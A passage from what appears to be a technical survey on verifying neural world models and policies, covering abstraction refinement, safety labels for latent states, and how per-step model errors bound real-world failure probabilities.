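$$f(f(x)) = 0.25x + 0.3$$

which is at least 0.3, while q1 ends at 0.25. No run is still in q1 after two steps, so the path is spurious. Because a single move from q1 to q1 is real, the test has to cover the path as a whole rather than one transition at a time.

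Splitting q1 in the middle, at 0.125, removes its loop. Splitting q3 at 0.625 leaves a loop on the lower half, whose outputs range from 0.45 to 0.5125, so the program splits that half again at 0.5625.

| Cell | Values of $x$ | Values of $f(x)$ | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1a | 0 to 0.125 | 0.2 to 0.2625 | q1b, q2 |
| q1b | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.2625 to 0.325 | q2 |
| q2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.325 to 0.45 | q2 |
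| q3a | 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.45 to 0.48125 | q2 |
| q3b | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.48125 to 0.5125 | q2, q3a |
| q3c | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.5125 to 0.575 | q3a, q3b |
| q4 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.575 to 0.7 | q3b, q3c |

The only remaining loop is on q2, so every path reaches q2 within four steps. The network itself always reaches it within three. The four-step path through q4, q3c, q3b and q3a is also spurious, but it doesn't affect this property.

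A better split would have produced one fewer cell. Points in q3 below 0.6 leave it immediately, and the rest stay for one more step. Splitting q3 once at 0.59 nearly separates these two groups and removes the loop. The resulting abstraction has six cells and proves the exact bound of three steps.

### Testing a path through a trained network

For a larger network, the program can start with a quick test. It computes the range of outputs from the path's first cell, keeps only the part inside the second cell, computes the range of outputs from that part, and so on. If nothing is left at any step, the path is spurious. In the example, the outputs from q1 that stay in q1 lie between 0.2 and 0.25, and the network maps these to values between 0.3 and 0.325, outside q1. Running the network from sampled starting states can show that a path is real.

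If neither test is conclusive, a solver must search for a starting state that follows the whole path. The query contains one copy of the network for each step, so a 20-step path through a network with 300 hidden units produces a query with 6,000 units. Because the solver's worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the query, long counterexamples can be impossible to classify.

Probabilities complicate the test further because refuting a claim can take more than one path. Suppose the claim is that the three-state vehicle, starting in the safe state, fails within three steps with probability at most 0.03. The path safe, warning, failure has probability 0.02, which is too low to refute the claim, but adding the path that waits one step in safe brings the total to 0.038. The counterexample is therefore a set of paths, and the program has to compare the set's total probability in the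 abstraction with its total probability in the network. If the network has Gaussian noise, every path between cells is possible, so only the probabilities can be spurious.

### Splitting the most uncertain cells

Adams and colleagues, who build interval MDPs from neural dynamics models, refine their cells without testing any counterexamples. After each round, they have a lower bound $\check p(q)$ and an upper bound $\hat p(q)$ on the probability of completing the task from each cell $q$. They then give every cell the score

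$$\theta(q) = \big(\hat p(q) - \check p(q)\big) \sum_{a}\sum_{q'} \big(\hat P(q',a,q) - \check P(q',a,q)\big)$$

and split a fixed number of cells with the highest scores. The sum adds up the widths of the probability intervals on all transitions into the cell. In the noisy version of the ReLU example, suppose the task is to reach q2 within two steps. The scores are 0.41 for q1, 0 for q2, 0.79 for q3 and 0.17 for q4, so the program splits q3 first.

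Each split divides a cell along the dimension that the linear bounds on the network stretch the most. In the car example, this left wide cells where the outcome was already clear and put narrow ones around the corners of the obstacle. The final abstraction had roughly a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid made of its smallest cells would have. For the five-dimensional system, building the abstractions took an hour and a half of the two-hour total.

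The score is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for where the system starts. If a user cares about only one starting region, the program may repeatedly split uncertain cells that the system almost never reaches from that region.

### Adding predicates

Predicate abstraction groups states by which predicates, such as "$x \le 5$" or "$x = y + 1$", are true of them. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 groups, regardless of how many values $x$ and $y$ can take. Refinement adds a predicate that separates states wrongly grouped together.

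*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applies this refinement to neural policies acting in an environment with known rules. Its policy predicate abstraction includes only moves that the policy would choose. The policy adds another source of spurious paths. Suppose a group contains one state where the policy drives and another where it waits. A path may enter the group at the waiting state and leave by driving, although the policy would never drive from there. Vinzent and colleagues show that the program can handle such paths without an exact solver query over the whole sequence of decisions. In their experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe.

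*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on 26 planning problems, such as stacking blocks or driving a truck along a partly icy road. The problems have between about $10^4$ and $10^{45}$ states, and each verification had a 24-hour limit. The paper compares ordinary neural policies with formula networks, whose hidden units combine true-or-false features using "and" or "or". The features in this table come from the conditions in each problem's description.

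| Policy | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Out of time | Average share of test runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| formula network trained on the ordinary network's actions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| formula network trained on its action scores | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

Formula networks are much easier to verify than the networks they imitate. In one case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. But a proof about a formula network doesn't carry over to the original network. On one transport problem, the formula network was safe and the original was not.

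Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling alone for 18 of the 21 ordinary policies that ran out of time. It therefore makes sense to search for violations by simulation first, and to run the refinement loop only on policies where none are found.

If a learned dynamics model replaced the known rules, each query about a possible move would have to include the dynamics network as well as the policy. This would probably be difficult, since most of the ordinary policies already exceeded the time limit with simple rules and integer variables.

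### Merging and splitting neurons

One can also simplify the network instead of its state space. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, so any upper bound on the smaller network's output also holds for the original's.

Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

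$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$$

To merge its two hidden neurons, the method takes the larger of the two weights from each input and adds up the outgoing weights:

$$\bar N(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$$

The largest output is now 8 instead of 5, which is enough to prove that the original never exceeds 10. For a limit of 6, the solver returns the input (1, 0) as a counterexample. The original gives only 5 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious and the program splits the merged neuron again. In larger networks, the program picks the neuron to split by looking for a large difference in both the incoming weights and the neuron's value at the counterexample.

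The rule works only if raising a neuron's value always pushes the output in the same direction. To ensure this, the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies that have different outgoing connections. Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, or up to 1,200 after copying. Each query had a time limit of 20 hours, and the median times below cover the queries that both methods solved.

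| Queries | Solved by solver alone | Solved with merging | Median time, solver alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties of the advice | 35 | 58 | 63,671 seconds | 1,045 seconds |
| 900 on robustness to small input changes | 893 | 805 | 15.07 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

Merging is usually much faster, but it left more of the robustness queries unsolved. It also doesn't always produce a smaller network. For the 58 solved queries in the first row, the final networks averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar ranges of values over the inputs in question.

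All these queries concern a single evaluation, not a path. For a dynamics model, the method could help compute where each cell leads. It would give an upper bound on each coordinate of the next state and, when applied to the negated coordinate, a lower bound.

### Retraining between checks

If developers can still change the network, they can make it easier to abstract. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trains a policy on cells instead of individual states, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier then needs to evaluate the policy only once per cell.

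Trainify, a system from 2022, combines this with refinement. It starts with wide cells, trains a policy, and checks the required properties using the environment's known equations. If a check fails, it splits the cells in the counterexample and resumes training. It doesn't test whether the counterexample is spurious, so some rounds of training may be unnecessary.

Trainify limits the number of cells by splitting only the dimensions that appear in the property. For a car that has to reach a hilltop, the property involves position but not speed. If a spurious path exists because a cell combines slow and fast cars, splitting the cell by position may never remove the path, although retraining might.

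On six small control tasks, Trainify proved the required property for all 16 pairs of network and property that its developers tried. The networks had up to three layers of 200 units, and the average check time ranged from about one second to 54 minutes, depending on the task. Rewards were close to those from ordinary training. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which also puts a verifier in the training loop, reports that its method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks.

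Counterexamples can also serve as training data. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller together with a certificate and uses a solver to search for violations. Each time the solver finds one, the program adds points sampled near it to the training set, stopping when the solver finds no more.

Retraining is less suitable for dynamics models than for policies because a dynamics model has to match the environment, while a policy can be any function that performs the task. Retraining a dynamics model until a safety property holds could make it predict fewer crashes than actually occur.

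### When the loop ends

Refining a network with merged neurons must end if the solver finishes every query, because enough splits restore the original network. Predicate refinement over finitely many states also ends if each new predicate separates at least two states from the same group, but this guarantee has little practical value when there are $10^{44}$ states.

Splitting cells in a continuous space may go on forever, even if the property is true. In the ReLU example, runs that start at 0.3 or below approach 0.4 without reaching it. Suppose every state from 0.4 upwards is unsafe. The range computed for the last safe cell always ends at exactly 0.4, so the program gives that cell a transition to the unsafe region. Splitting the cell creates a narrower one with the same problem. If the unsafe region started at 0.41, the proof would need no splits, because no state below 0.41 has an output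 above 0.405.

The same thing happens where a policy switches between actions. If the policy brakes on one side of a diagonal line in the plane of speed and distance, rectangular cells can't follow the line exactly. Halving the cells' width roughly halves the total area of the cells on the line, but some cells always contain states with both actions. Whether this prevents a proof depends on how close the line is to the unsafe states.

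| What the program refines | Must the loop end? | What an unfinished run establishes |
|---|---|---|
| cells of a continuous space | no | safety from every cell that has no path to failure, or valid probability bounds |
| predicates over finitely many states | yes, if every step separates some states | safety from every group that has no path to failure |
| merged neurons | yes, if the solver finishes every query | any limit on the output proved so far |
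| cells and policy together | no | only the properties proved for the latest policy |

In the ReLU example, stopping after the split of q1 would already prove that every run from below 0.5 reaches q2. The probability bounds from Adams and colleagues' method are valid for every grid, so a user can stop refining once the bounds are tight enough. A spurious or untested counterexample from the last round is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

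Of the methods covered here, only Adams and colleagues' scheme refines an abstraction of learned dynamics, and it does not use counterexamples. The methods that use counterexamples refine abstractions of controllers, either in environments with known rules or one evaluation at a time. The published results for Trainify, policy predicate abstraction on the 26 planning problems, neuron merging and Adams and colleagues' scheme all omit the number of refinement steps, so it is hard to judge how efficiently each method chooses its splits.

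## Attaching safety predicates to latent states

A model checker can prove that a latent model never becomes unsafe only if the unsafe latent states are labelled, and latent vectors don't come with labels. Without labels, the set of unsafe states is empty and every model passes the check, including one that crashes in every run. The earlier examples assumed the labels were given. For a network that works on images, the labels usually have to be learned too, and errors in them affect the result of the check however faithful the abstraction is.

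The safe rule is to mark a latent state unsafe if the encoder maps even one unsafe real state to it. Four labeling methods follow this rule to different degrees.

| Source of the labels | What someone must know in advance | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| bits copied from the environment's labels | a function that gives the correct label for any environment state | the latent transition predicts the wrong bits |
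| classifier trained on latent states | recorded examples of safe and unsafe states | a failure counts as safe |
| violation predictor inside the world model | a signal from the environment at every violation | a failure gets too low a probability |
| regions mapped through the encoder | the exact shape of each unsafe region | part of a region falls outside its mapped version |

### Copying labels into the code

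Delgrange and colleagues encode each environment state as a string of bits and reserve one bit for each predicate. They assume the labelling function is known, and the encoder copies its output into the reserved bits. Environment states with different labels therefore can never share a latent state, and the checker can read the label from those bits.

The codes have only 9 to 16 bits, to keep the models small enough for model checkers to handle, and the reserved bits take up some of these. With 9 bits and three predicates, six bits remain, so each combination of labels has only 64 latent states.

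The copied bits are correct for any state the encoder processes. During model checking, however, the latent transition generates the bits, and it may predict "no collision" where a collision would occur. The transition loss includes this error, so the earlier bound on reachability covers it. The labelling function is often a bigger obstacle than this error. In a simulator, "the pole has fallen over" is a comparison between two numbers, but nobody can write a formula that recognises spilled rice in a camera image.

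### Training a classifier on latent states

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a learned function $\ell(z)$ and treats every latent state with $\ell(z) < 0$ as unsafe. One can train this classifier after the world model, so the approach works for an existing network. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a failure with a single image at runtime and treats latent states as unsafe if they are similar enough to the image. It could miss a failure that looks different from the image.

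In a finite abstraction, each safety label has to apply to a whole cell. Methods that bound a network's output over a cell can also bound a classifier's output, so a program can mark every cell where the classifier might report a failure. These labels account for every failure the classifier could report, but the classifier's output may still be incorrect for the real system.

No classifier can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball in a maze that contains a block at a random position. An action is a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The block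 is visible in the images, but the world model's latent state was almost identical for both scenes in a pair.

One study compared a classifier on the finished world model with two alternatives: a label predictor trained together with the world model, and a separate encoder trained on the safety labels alone.

| Where the labels enter | Scene pairs told apart | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions marked as hazards | Safe actions that share a cell with a hazard |
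|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier on the finished world model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 96–97% |
| predictor trained with the world model | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 94–96% |
| separate encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 44–46% |

The overall miss rates are similar because Mootz and colleagues set each threshold by conformal calibration, with a 2% limit on misses. They ran each classifier on 598 held-out hazards and used the 11th-lowest score as the threshold. A new hazard from the same distribution then has at most an 11 in 599 chance of scoring below the threshold, which is within the limit. This works even for a poor classifier, though typically with more false alarms.

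The last column matters most for model checking. It comes from dividing the latent space into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins. A finite model has one label per cell, so marking every cell that contains a hazard would rule out nearly all safe actions for the first two designs. With 200 clusters, this labeling would still rule out 84–86% of safe actions for the finished world model, compared with 37% for the separate encoder. These figures come from one simulated maze and one world model.

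### Predicting violations inside the world model

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) give the world model an extra output that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety specification. They train it jointly with the outputs for observations and rewards, and give violations three times the normal weight because they are rare. Joint training should encourage the encoder to keep whatever the predictor needs, but the maze results show that it may have little effect.

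The agent must visit unsafe states to learn to recognize them. In a grid world with a fixed layout, agents that used the predictor to block actions committed 1,262 violations during training, compared with 2,306 for agents without it. After training, agents with the predictor averaged 0.30 violations per episode, and those without it averaged 2.25. With randomly generated layouts, the averages were 4.50 with the predictor and 33.7 without it. These results also depend on the learned dynamics and on how actions are blocked, so they don't measure how many failures the predictor misses. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety in the true environment.

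### Mapping regions through the encoder

Reed and colleagues need no recorded failures because they start from the shape of each unsafe region. The expanded hull of sampled points, described earlier, contains the whole encoded region with confidence $1-\delta$. If there are several unsafe regions, Reed and colleagues divide $\delta$ among the regions. With $\delta = 0.00001$ and ten obstacles, each hull must contain its encoded region with 99.9999% confidence. Methods that bound the encoder's output could remove this uncertainty, but they take much more computation.

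This confidence covers unsampled points in the region, which a classifier's measured accuracy does not. However, the method relies on a convex encoder and on unsafe regions that are convex in the original coordinates. A box around an obstacle is convex, but the set of all images that show a spill is not, because the average of two such images may not show a spill.

### Hidden facts and past events

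Some predicates depend on facts that the sensors don't record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax below 72°C, which is hard to judge from a colour camera. In another task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and the camera can't show whether there is rice inside until some spills.

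A safety label needs separate error rates for safe and unsafe states, in addition to the probe controls described earlier. A simple probe on the camera images labelled 87% of the wax states correctly, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. With infrared images, balanced accuracy was 98%.

Kim and colleagues also ran their world models for 16 steps on held-out recordings and compared the predicted labels with the real outcomes. Their results imply these error rates:

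| Task | Sensors | Failures predicted as safe | Safe outcomes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| wax | camera | 18% | 17% |
| wax | camera and infrared | 20% | 0.4% |
| rice | camera | 6% | 0.4% |
| rice | camera and touch | 6% | 0% |

Infrared images removed nearly all the false alarms in the wax task but didn't reduce the share of missed failures. The difference was much larger on the real robot, where the controller trained with only the camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the one with infrared lifted it every time. A third controller used only the camera when deployed, but its world model had learned to predict infrared images during training. It also lifted the pan every time, though at less consistent temperatures.

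If a hidden fact can't be inferred, the cautious choice is to mark every latent state that might lead to failure as unsafe. Kim and colleagues did something similar in the rice task by lowering the threshold for stopping the robot. The robot then spilled rice from a full bottle in 14% of trials, with or without touch sensing. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only model allowed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the model with touch.

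Predicates about the past are easier if the relevant events were observable. A single image can't show that "the car stopped before entering the junction", but the latent states only need the labels "stopped" and "in the junction", because the automaton that the checker builds from the temporal formula tracks the order. He et al. instead label violations of whole temporal formulas, so their predictor may need information about the past that the latent state doesn't contain. This problem doesn't arise in their experiments because the formulas concern only the agent's current position.

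### How missed failures change the answer

Let $p$ be the true probability that a run ends in failure, $m$ the share of failures that the classifier misses, and $f$ the share of safe runs that it marks as failures. If the abstraction is otherwise perfect, the checker reports

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the computed probability of failure is 0.01, and the classifier misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms. The true probability is then 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125. This correction is small, but it assumes the classifier has the same miss rate whatever the system does.

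That assumption fails when someone chooses a policy by minimising the reported probability. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a main road or a narrow alley. It often scrapes the wall in the alley, but the classifier misses nearly all scrapes because its training data contained few of them.

| Route | True failure probability | Failures missed | Reported failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| main road | 0.0125 | 20% | 0.010 |
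| alley | 0.30 | 98% | 0.006 |

The optimiser picks the alley, which is 24 times as dangerous. Making a failure undetectable improves its objective as much as preventing the failure does, and is often easier. A model checker that computes the safest policy is also such an optimiser.

The experiments confirm that miss rates depend on behaviour. In the maze, the classifier on the finished world model missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, so the miss rate would be higher for a policy that avoids walls but often runs into the block. In the rice task, the camera-only model missed 6% of failures in the recordings. But when a policy tipped a full bottle, the model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The recordings probably include many moments when the spill was already visible.

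Optimisation can also exploit errors in the world model's dynamics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model with too little training data that predicts a robot jumping from the failure region to a safe place. Even a perfect classifier would miss this error, because the predicted state is itself safe. It therefore makes sense to measure missed failures again on real runs of the optimised policy. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on random actions and left calibration on a planner's actions for future work.

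### Predicates that the learner invents

A program can also learn its own predicates. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) presents Latplan, which learns from unlabelled pairs of images taken before and after a move. An autoencoder compresses each image into a string of bits, and each bit serves as a predicate. Latplan then learns which bits each action requires and changes, so that an ordinary planner can search for a solution. The paper tests Latplan on image versions of the 8-puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi and the puzzle game LightsOut. A 2021 version assumes the domain is deterministic and fully observable.

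The result is a finite model whose predicates have no names. One bit may mean that a certain tile is in the corner, and another may mean nothing a person could describe. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) explains that Latplan turns its plans back into images because nobody can interpret the bits directly. A person can look through the images for a ten-step plan, but not for every state, since even a 20-bit code has over a million. To check "never unsafe", someone has to identify which combinations of bits are unsafe. This takes labelled examples, which brings back the problem of training a classifier.

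Learned predicates can also hide uncertainty. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) trains a network to predict them from images and rounds each probability to true or false before planning. If the cutoff is 0.5, a predicate with probability 0.49 becomes false. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the probabilities and uses predicates that people have named. In its example, a network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle ahead, and a written rule gives a 0.9 probability of crashing if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the network had wrongly assigned 0.2 to the obstacle, the calculated probability of safety would be 0.82.

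Large pretrained models can suggest predicates with readable names. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) combines such suggestions with feedback from data. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gets candidate predicates from a model and keeps the set that best helps a planner find, with little computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. This criterion doesn't reward safety, so the method could drop "the cup is close to the edge" if the cup never falls in the demonstrations. A readable name also doesn't guarantee that the predicate is true in the right states.

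Another option is to give the latent variables physical meanings. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that the lack of a direct link between latent states and physical quantities limits safety verification. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) trains latent variables to match quantities such as position, using approximate information instead of exact values, but it requires partial knowledge of the dynamics. With a latent variable for position, "collision" can be written as a simple formula, but the formula must allow for errors in that variable. If a collision means coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle and the latent position can be wrong by 0.1 m, the unsafe label has to cover every latent position within 0.6 m.

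## What a verified property says about the real environment

Suppose a model checker proves that a finite abstraction of a neural driving model fails within 100 steps with probability at most 0.01. The same bound holds for the network if the abstraction is sound and the network's starting state lies in one of the checker's initial cells. Both conditions concern the network, which is a known function, so a program can prove them, at least for small networks.

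The number applies to a real car only if three more conditions hold. The network's predictions must be close to what the car does in every situation that can arise. The car must start in a situation that the encoder maps to a checked cell, and the labels must mark every real failure. These conditions depend on the road as well as the network, so no calculation on the weights can establish them.

### How one-step errors add up

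The network predicts a distribution over next latent states. Observing the environment's real next state many times and encoding each observation would give another distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between these two distributions, at any step and after any history.

Two distributions at this distance share all but $\varepsilon$ of their probability. One can therefore simulate the network and the environment side by side so that their next states are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. While the two runs remain identical, the policy picks the same actions in both. They stay identical for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the probability of any event during those steps differs by at most

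$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Steps | $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

With an error of 0.001 per step, a failure probability of 0.01 over 100 steps, checked on the model, allows a real failure probability of up to about 0.105. The bound can't be improved in general, because if the model never crashes and the real car crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, their crash probabilities after 100 steps differ by exactly the 0.095 in the table.

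*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to defend proofs that rely on an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets a specification in the model for $n$ steps meets it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

The formula gives no useful bound for a network that predicts a single exact position, because even a tiny error makes the total variation distance 1. Such a network needs a bound on distances instead, like the one given earlier for extracted programs.

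### When 0.001 is only an average

Measured errors are usually averages over one policy's data, as in the local-loss bounds described earlier. An average is enough if the same policy keeps running and starts from its long-run distribution of states. The errors over 100 steps then add up to at most 0.1, so the real failure probability is at most 0.11. This guarantee does not cover a particular starting state or a different policy.

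Delgrange's warehouse robot, whose world model has never encountered the forklifts in a shortcut, shows how much the checked and real failure probabilities can differ. Suppose the robot spent 0.2% of its steps in the shortcut while collecting data. Each such step carries a 50% chance of a collision, but the model predicts none. The error is 0.5 on those steps and zero elsewhere, so the average is exactly 0.001. A planner then takes the shortcut five times in 100 steps to save time. The checked failure probability is still 0.01, while the real one is at least $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 0.97.

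If the new policy takes each action in each state at most $C$ times as often as the old one, the corrected bound on the difference over $n$ steps is $nC\varepsilon$. Here the shortcut's share of steps rises from 0.2% to 5%, so $C = 25$ and the bound is 2.5, which is too large to rule out any failure probability. In practice, $C$ is also unknown before deployment because it depends on where the new policy leads in the real environment.

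Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. The proposed remedy is to keep updating the estimates as the agent learns, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it. A related technique, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of world models that all fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. With so little data from the shortcut, some models in the set should still contain forklifts. But Delgrange notes that the established versions need extensive data and don't scale to general state spaces.

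### What each kind of guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | What it covers | Main assumption | Can anyone test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | every state and action in a region | a known Lipschitz constant or function-space norm for the real dynamics | data can refute it but not confirm it |
| average under a policy | the states and actions that this policy visits, weighted by how often | ergodicity, meaning that every run approaches the same long-run distribution | runs from different starts can expose a violation but not rule one out |
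| probabilistic over the sample | new draws from the sampled distribution, at a stated confidence | independent draws from a distribution that stays the same | the tester can arrange independence; later changes are untestable in advance |
| all three | – | full observability | partly: if earlier observations improve the predictions, the current one is incomplete |
| all three | – | correct labels | partly: comparison with human judgments gives error rates for the situations tested |

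A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so measurements at some points bound its values at others. Suppose the prediction error is at most 0.001 at test points spaced 0.1 apart, and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Halfway between two test points, the error could be as large as 0.101. Keeping it below 0.002 requires a spacing of 0.001, which means about 1,000 points in one dimension and $10^{18}$ in six. The function-space norm $B$ in Reed and colleagues' method plays a similar role.

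No finite set of measurements can prove that the assumed constant is large enough, although two nearby measurements that differ by more than it allows prove that it is too small. Collisions are especially difficult because a car's speed changes almost instantly on impact, so any valid constant would have to be very large.

Many guarantees in the literature don't cover the environment. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, only three of the listed methods for verifying reinforcement-learning policies check more than one step. The others check single decisions, so an error in the dynamics model can't invalidate their guarantees.

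### Widening the transition intervals

One can include the model error in the abstraction instead of correcting the checker's answer afterwards. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$, every real transition probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of the network's. A program can therefore widen each probability interval in an interval MDP by $\varepsilon$ at both ends and check the resulting model.

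This allows the error to differ between states. Suppose the model of the three-state vehicle is exact in the safe state but may be wrong by 0.01 in the warning state. The probability of moving from warning to failure then lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and the worst-case probability of failure within three steps rises from 0.040 to 0.042. The general formula, with an error of 0.01 in every state, would give 0.070.

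Transitions to which the network gives probability zero also need wider intervals, from 0 to $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the abstraction leaves out events that the network has failed to learn. But if every cell can move to failure with probability 0.001, the worst-case probability of eventually failing is 1. A proof that the network never reaches failure then becomes an upper bound on the probability of failure of 0.095 within 100 steps and 0.632 within 1,000. Proving that failure never happens requires showing that certain transitions are physically impossible, for instance because a car can't travel 50 metres in a tenth of a second.

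Widening the intervals protects only against errors no larger than $\varepsilon$. If the estimate comes from a car with new brakes, the real probabilities may move outside the intervals as the brakes wear. Adding brake wear to the state would help, but only if the modeler thinks of it and a sensor can measure it.

### Testing the model against the environment

The conformance tests described earlier compare an automaton with a network. A similar test can compare a model with its environment by applying the same actions to both and checking whether the model allows each transition that occurs in the environment. If an abstraction predicts a set of next cells, one observed transition outside that set proves that the abstraction is not sound for the environment.

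Passing the tests gives only a statistical result. If 2,995 independent transitions contain no violation, then with 95% confidence, violations make up less than 0.1% of the sampled distribution. A worst-case guarantee would require this to hold in every cell. Adams and colleagues' five-dimensional abstraction has about 15,000 cells and three actions, so testing all 45,000 combinations this way would take about 135 million transitions. Having 95% confidence in all 45,000 results at once would take about 617 million. Even then, the tests could miss a small dangerous region inside a cell.

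A model that allows every transition passes every test, so a pass is useful only if the model also rules out enough transitions to prove a property. Predicted probabilities are harder to test, because one crash from the warning state is consistent with a crash probability of either 0.1 or 0.2. Telling them apart takes many visits to that state, and a real road, unlike a network, can't be reset to exactly the same state each time.

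Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This conclusion is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the test. At 95% confidence, the result supports only a limit of about three failures per million miles. They add that the conclusion may stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them.

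For one fixed policy, validating the model isn't obviously less work than testing the whole system. Twenty-seven runs of 100 steps without a failure show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per run is below 0.105. Those runs total 2,700 steps, slightly fewer than it took to bound violations at 0.1%. A validated model saves effort when people reuse it for other policies and properties, but an average error is no longer sufficient when the policy changes.

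### Certifying one transition at a time

A model is rarely accurate everywhere, so in *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to identify the individual transitions that it gets right. They consider an agent whose internal model can't be inspected, so they infer the model's probabilities from the agent's choices.

Let $p$ be the probability that an action in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent must choose between achieving this transition exactly $r$ times in $n$ attempts and achieving it exactly $r+1$ times. The goal of $r$ successes is more likely to be met when $p$ is below $(r+1)/(n+1)$. If $p = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, an optimal agent chooses $r+1$ successes for every $r$ up to 19 and switches to $r$ successes at $r = 20$. This places $p$ between 20/101 and 21/101, and the midpoint gives an estimate of 0.203.

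Real agents are not optimal. If the agent's success probability on these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, with $\delta$ below 0.5, the error of the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this error is 0.0067 in the example. That is small for one transition, but if every step had two possible outcomes and an error of this size, the formula would allow a difference of 0.49 over 100 steps.

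The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a deterministic policy. More importantly, the certification algorithm needs the true value of $p$, or a reliable estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. The certificate therefore shows that an agent's behaviour fits a probability that someone has already measured. Lu and colleagues call this a "scoped audit" and make no claim about transitions that aren't certified. They also prove that behaviour alone can't replace the measurement, because if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good.

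In a maze with 625 states, the agent consistently found near-optimal routes when a key and a door were placed at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. This suggests that the certificates identify something useful, although they are easiest to obtain in a maze with known probabilities.

### Can a proof about a model support a claim about the world?

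Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide a world model, a formal safety specification, and a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They argue that without a world model, developers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what effects those outputs have. They also point out that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

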